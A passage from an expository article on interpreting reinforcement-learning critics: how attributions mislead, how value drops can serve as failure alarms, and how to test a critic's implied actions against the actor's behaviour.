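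Minesweeper is a less extreme case. Beechey and colleagues found that opened squares raised the predicted value and unopened ones lowered it, since more open squares mean less uncertainty. The attributions for behaviour and performance instead highlighted the one clue that located the second mine.

Behaviour attributions also have problems. The table assigns as much credit to distance as to direction, although a car that followed only the arrows would act identically. This is because the distance reveals which way the arrow points among the states the car visits, and the method gives credit for that information. Another version gives no credit to features the policy doesn't use, but it requires evaluating the policy on impossible combinations, such as the first sign's arrow with the second sign's distance. Beechey and colleagues also report that an earlier paper of theirs accidentally swapped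 the attributions for the two coordinates in a taxi task and then interpreted them, which shows how easy it is to find a reason for a number after seeing it.

### What the critic still reveals

Because the critic was fitted to rewards, its values partly show what training rewarded. The CoinRun critic's high values at the end wall pointed to a real flaw in the training levels, where the wall predicted the reward as well as the coin did. The Seaquest critic's lack of response to divers likewise matched the agent's failure to collect enough of them. But a critic learns what came before reward under the policies used to train it, which may differ from what caused the reward and from the goal of the current policy.

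A falling value can also signal coming failure. The Crafter agent's value was negative in about 72% of the states just before it walked into lava. How useful this is as an alarm depends on how often the value is negative at other times. The agent entered lava roughly once every 900 steps. If its value were negative in 5% of the other steps, there would be about 45 false alarms per lava entry, and fewer than 2% of the alarms would come right before one. False alarms do occur, as when the agent's own body caused a brief false drop in the CoinRun critic's value.

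In language models, the true value can fall sharply at a mistake. *TPPO* describes a maths solution in which the estimated chance of success fell by 0.992 after the false claim that an equation had only one solution. That estimate came from sampling continuations, not from a critic. The paper also reports that PPO critics did not reliably get even the direction of such changes right, and that further training didn't fix this. A drop in a critic's value is therefore worth using as a warning only after someone has counted how many failures such drops precede and how many they miss.

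### Checking the surface against behaviour

The most direct check compares the action that the surface implies with the action the actor takes, state by state. For the pendulum:

1. Choose states from recorded episodes, and keep swing-up and balancing separate. Add some states that the agent rarely visits.
2. In each state, try 21 torques in the simulator for one step and calculate r + γV_w(s′) for each, where V_w is the critic's output. The largest result gives the greedy torque.
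3. Record the actor's average torque in the same state, without its random noise.
4. Count the two as agreeing if they have the same sign and differ by less than, say, 0.5.
5. Record how much lower r + γV_w(s′) is for the actor's torque than for the greedy one.

A single agreement rate can be misleading. Suppose an episode has 50 steps of swinging up and 150 of balancing. A critic that agrees with the actor on every swing-up step but only half the balancing steps has an overall rate of 62.5%. A critic with the opposite pattern has a rate of 87.5%, even though its surface is useless for understanding how the agent swings up. Reporting the rate for each phase avoids this problem. Reporting it separately for large and small value differences also helps, because disagreement over a difference of 0.01 hardly matters.

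Text has too many possible actions to list, but one can sample several next steps and compare their values, as in the five-step test by Kazemnejad and colleagues. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* measures how large a margin must be for a comparison to be reliable, and ignores comparisons with smaller margins. The same method could be used to set the threshold for counting a disagreement.

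The agreement rate doesn't show whether the actor or the critic is wrong, but a simulator can test this. From a state where the two disagree, one set of runs takes the greedy action once and then follows the actor, and a second set takes the actor's own action instead. If the returns have a standard deviation of 5, then 1,250 runs of each give a standard error of 0.2 for the difference in average return. If the greedy action has the higher average, the surface contains an improvement that the actor has not learned. If it has the lower average, the critic's errors made the worse action score higher.

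Edits can also test the link between the critic and the actor. When removing a pickaxe lowers the Crafter critic's output, one can check whether the actor also becomes less likely to mine the diamond. If the value changes but the action doesn't, the critic may have learned that mining the diamond requires a pickaxe while the actor has not. The action can also change while the value stays the same, because a feature may determine which action is best without changing the expected reward.
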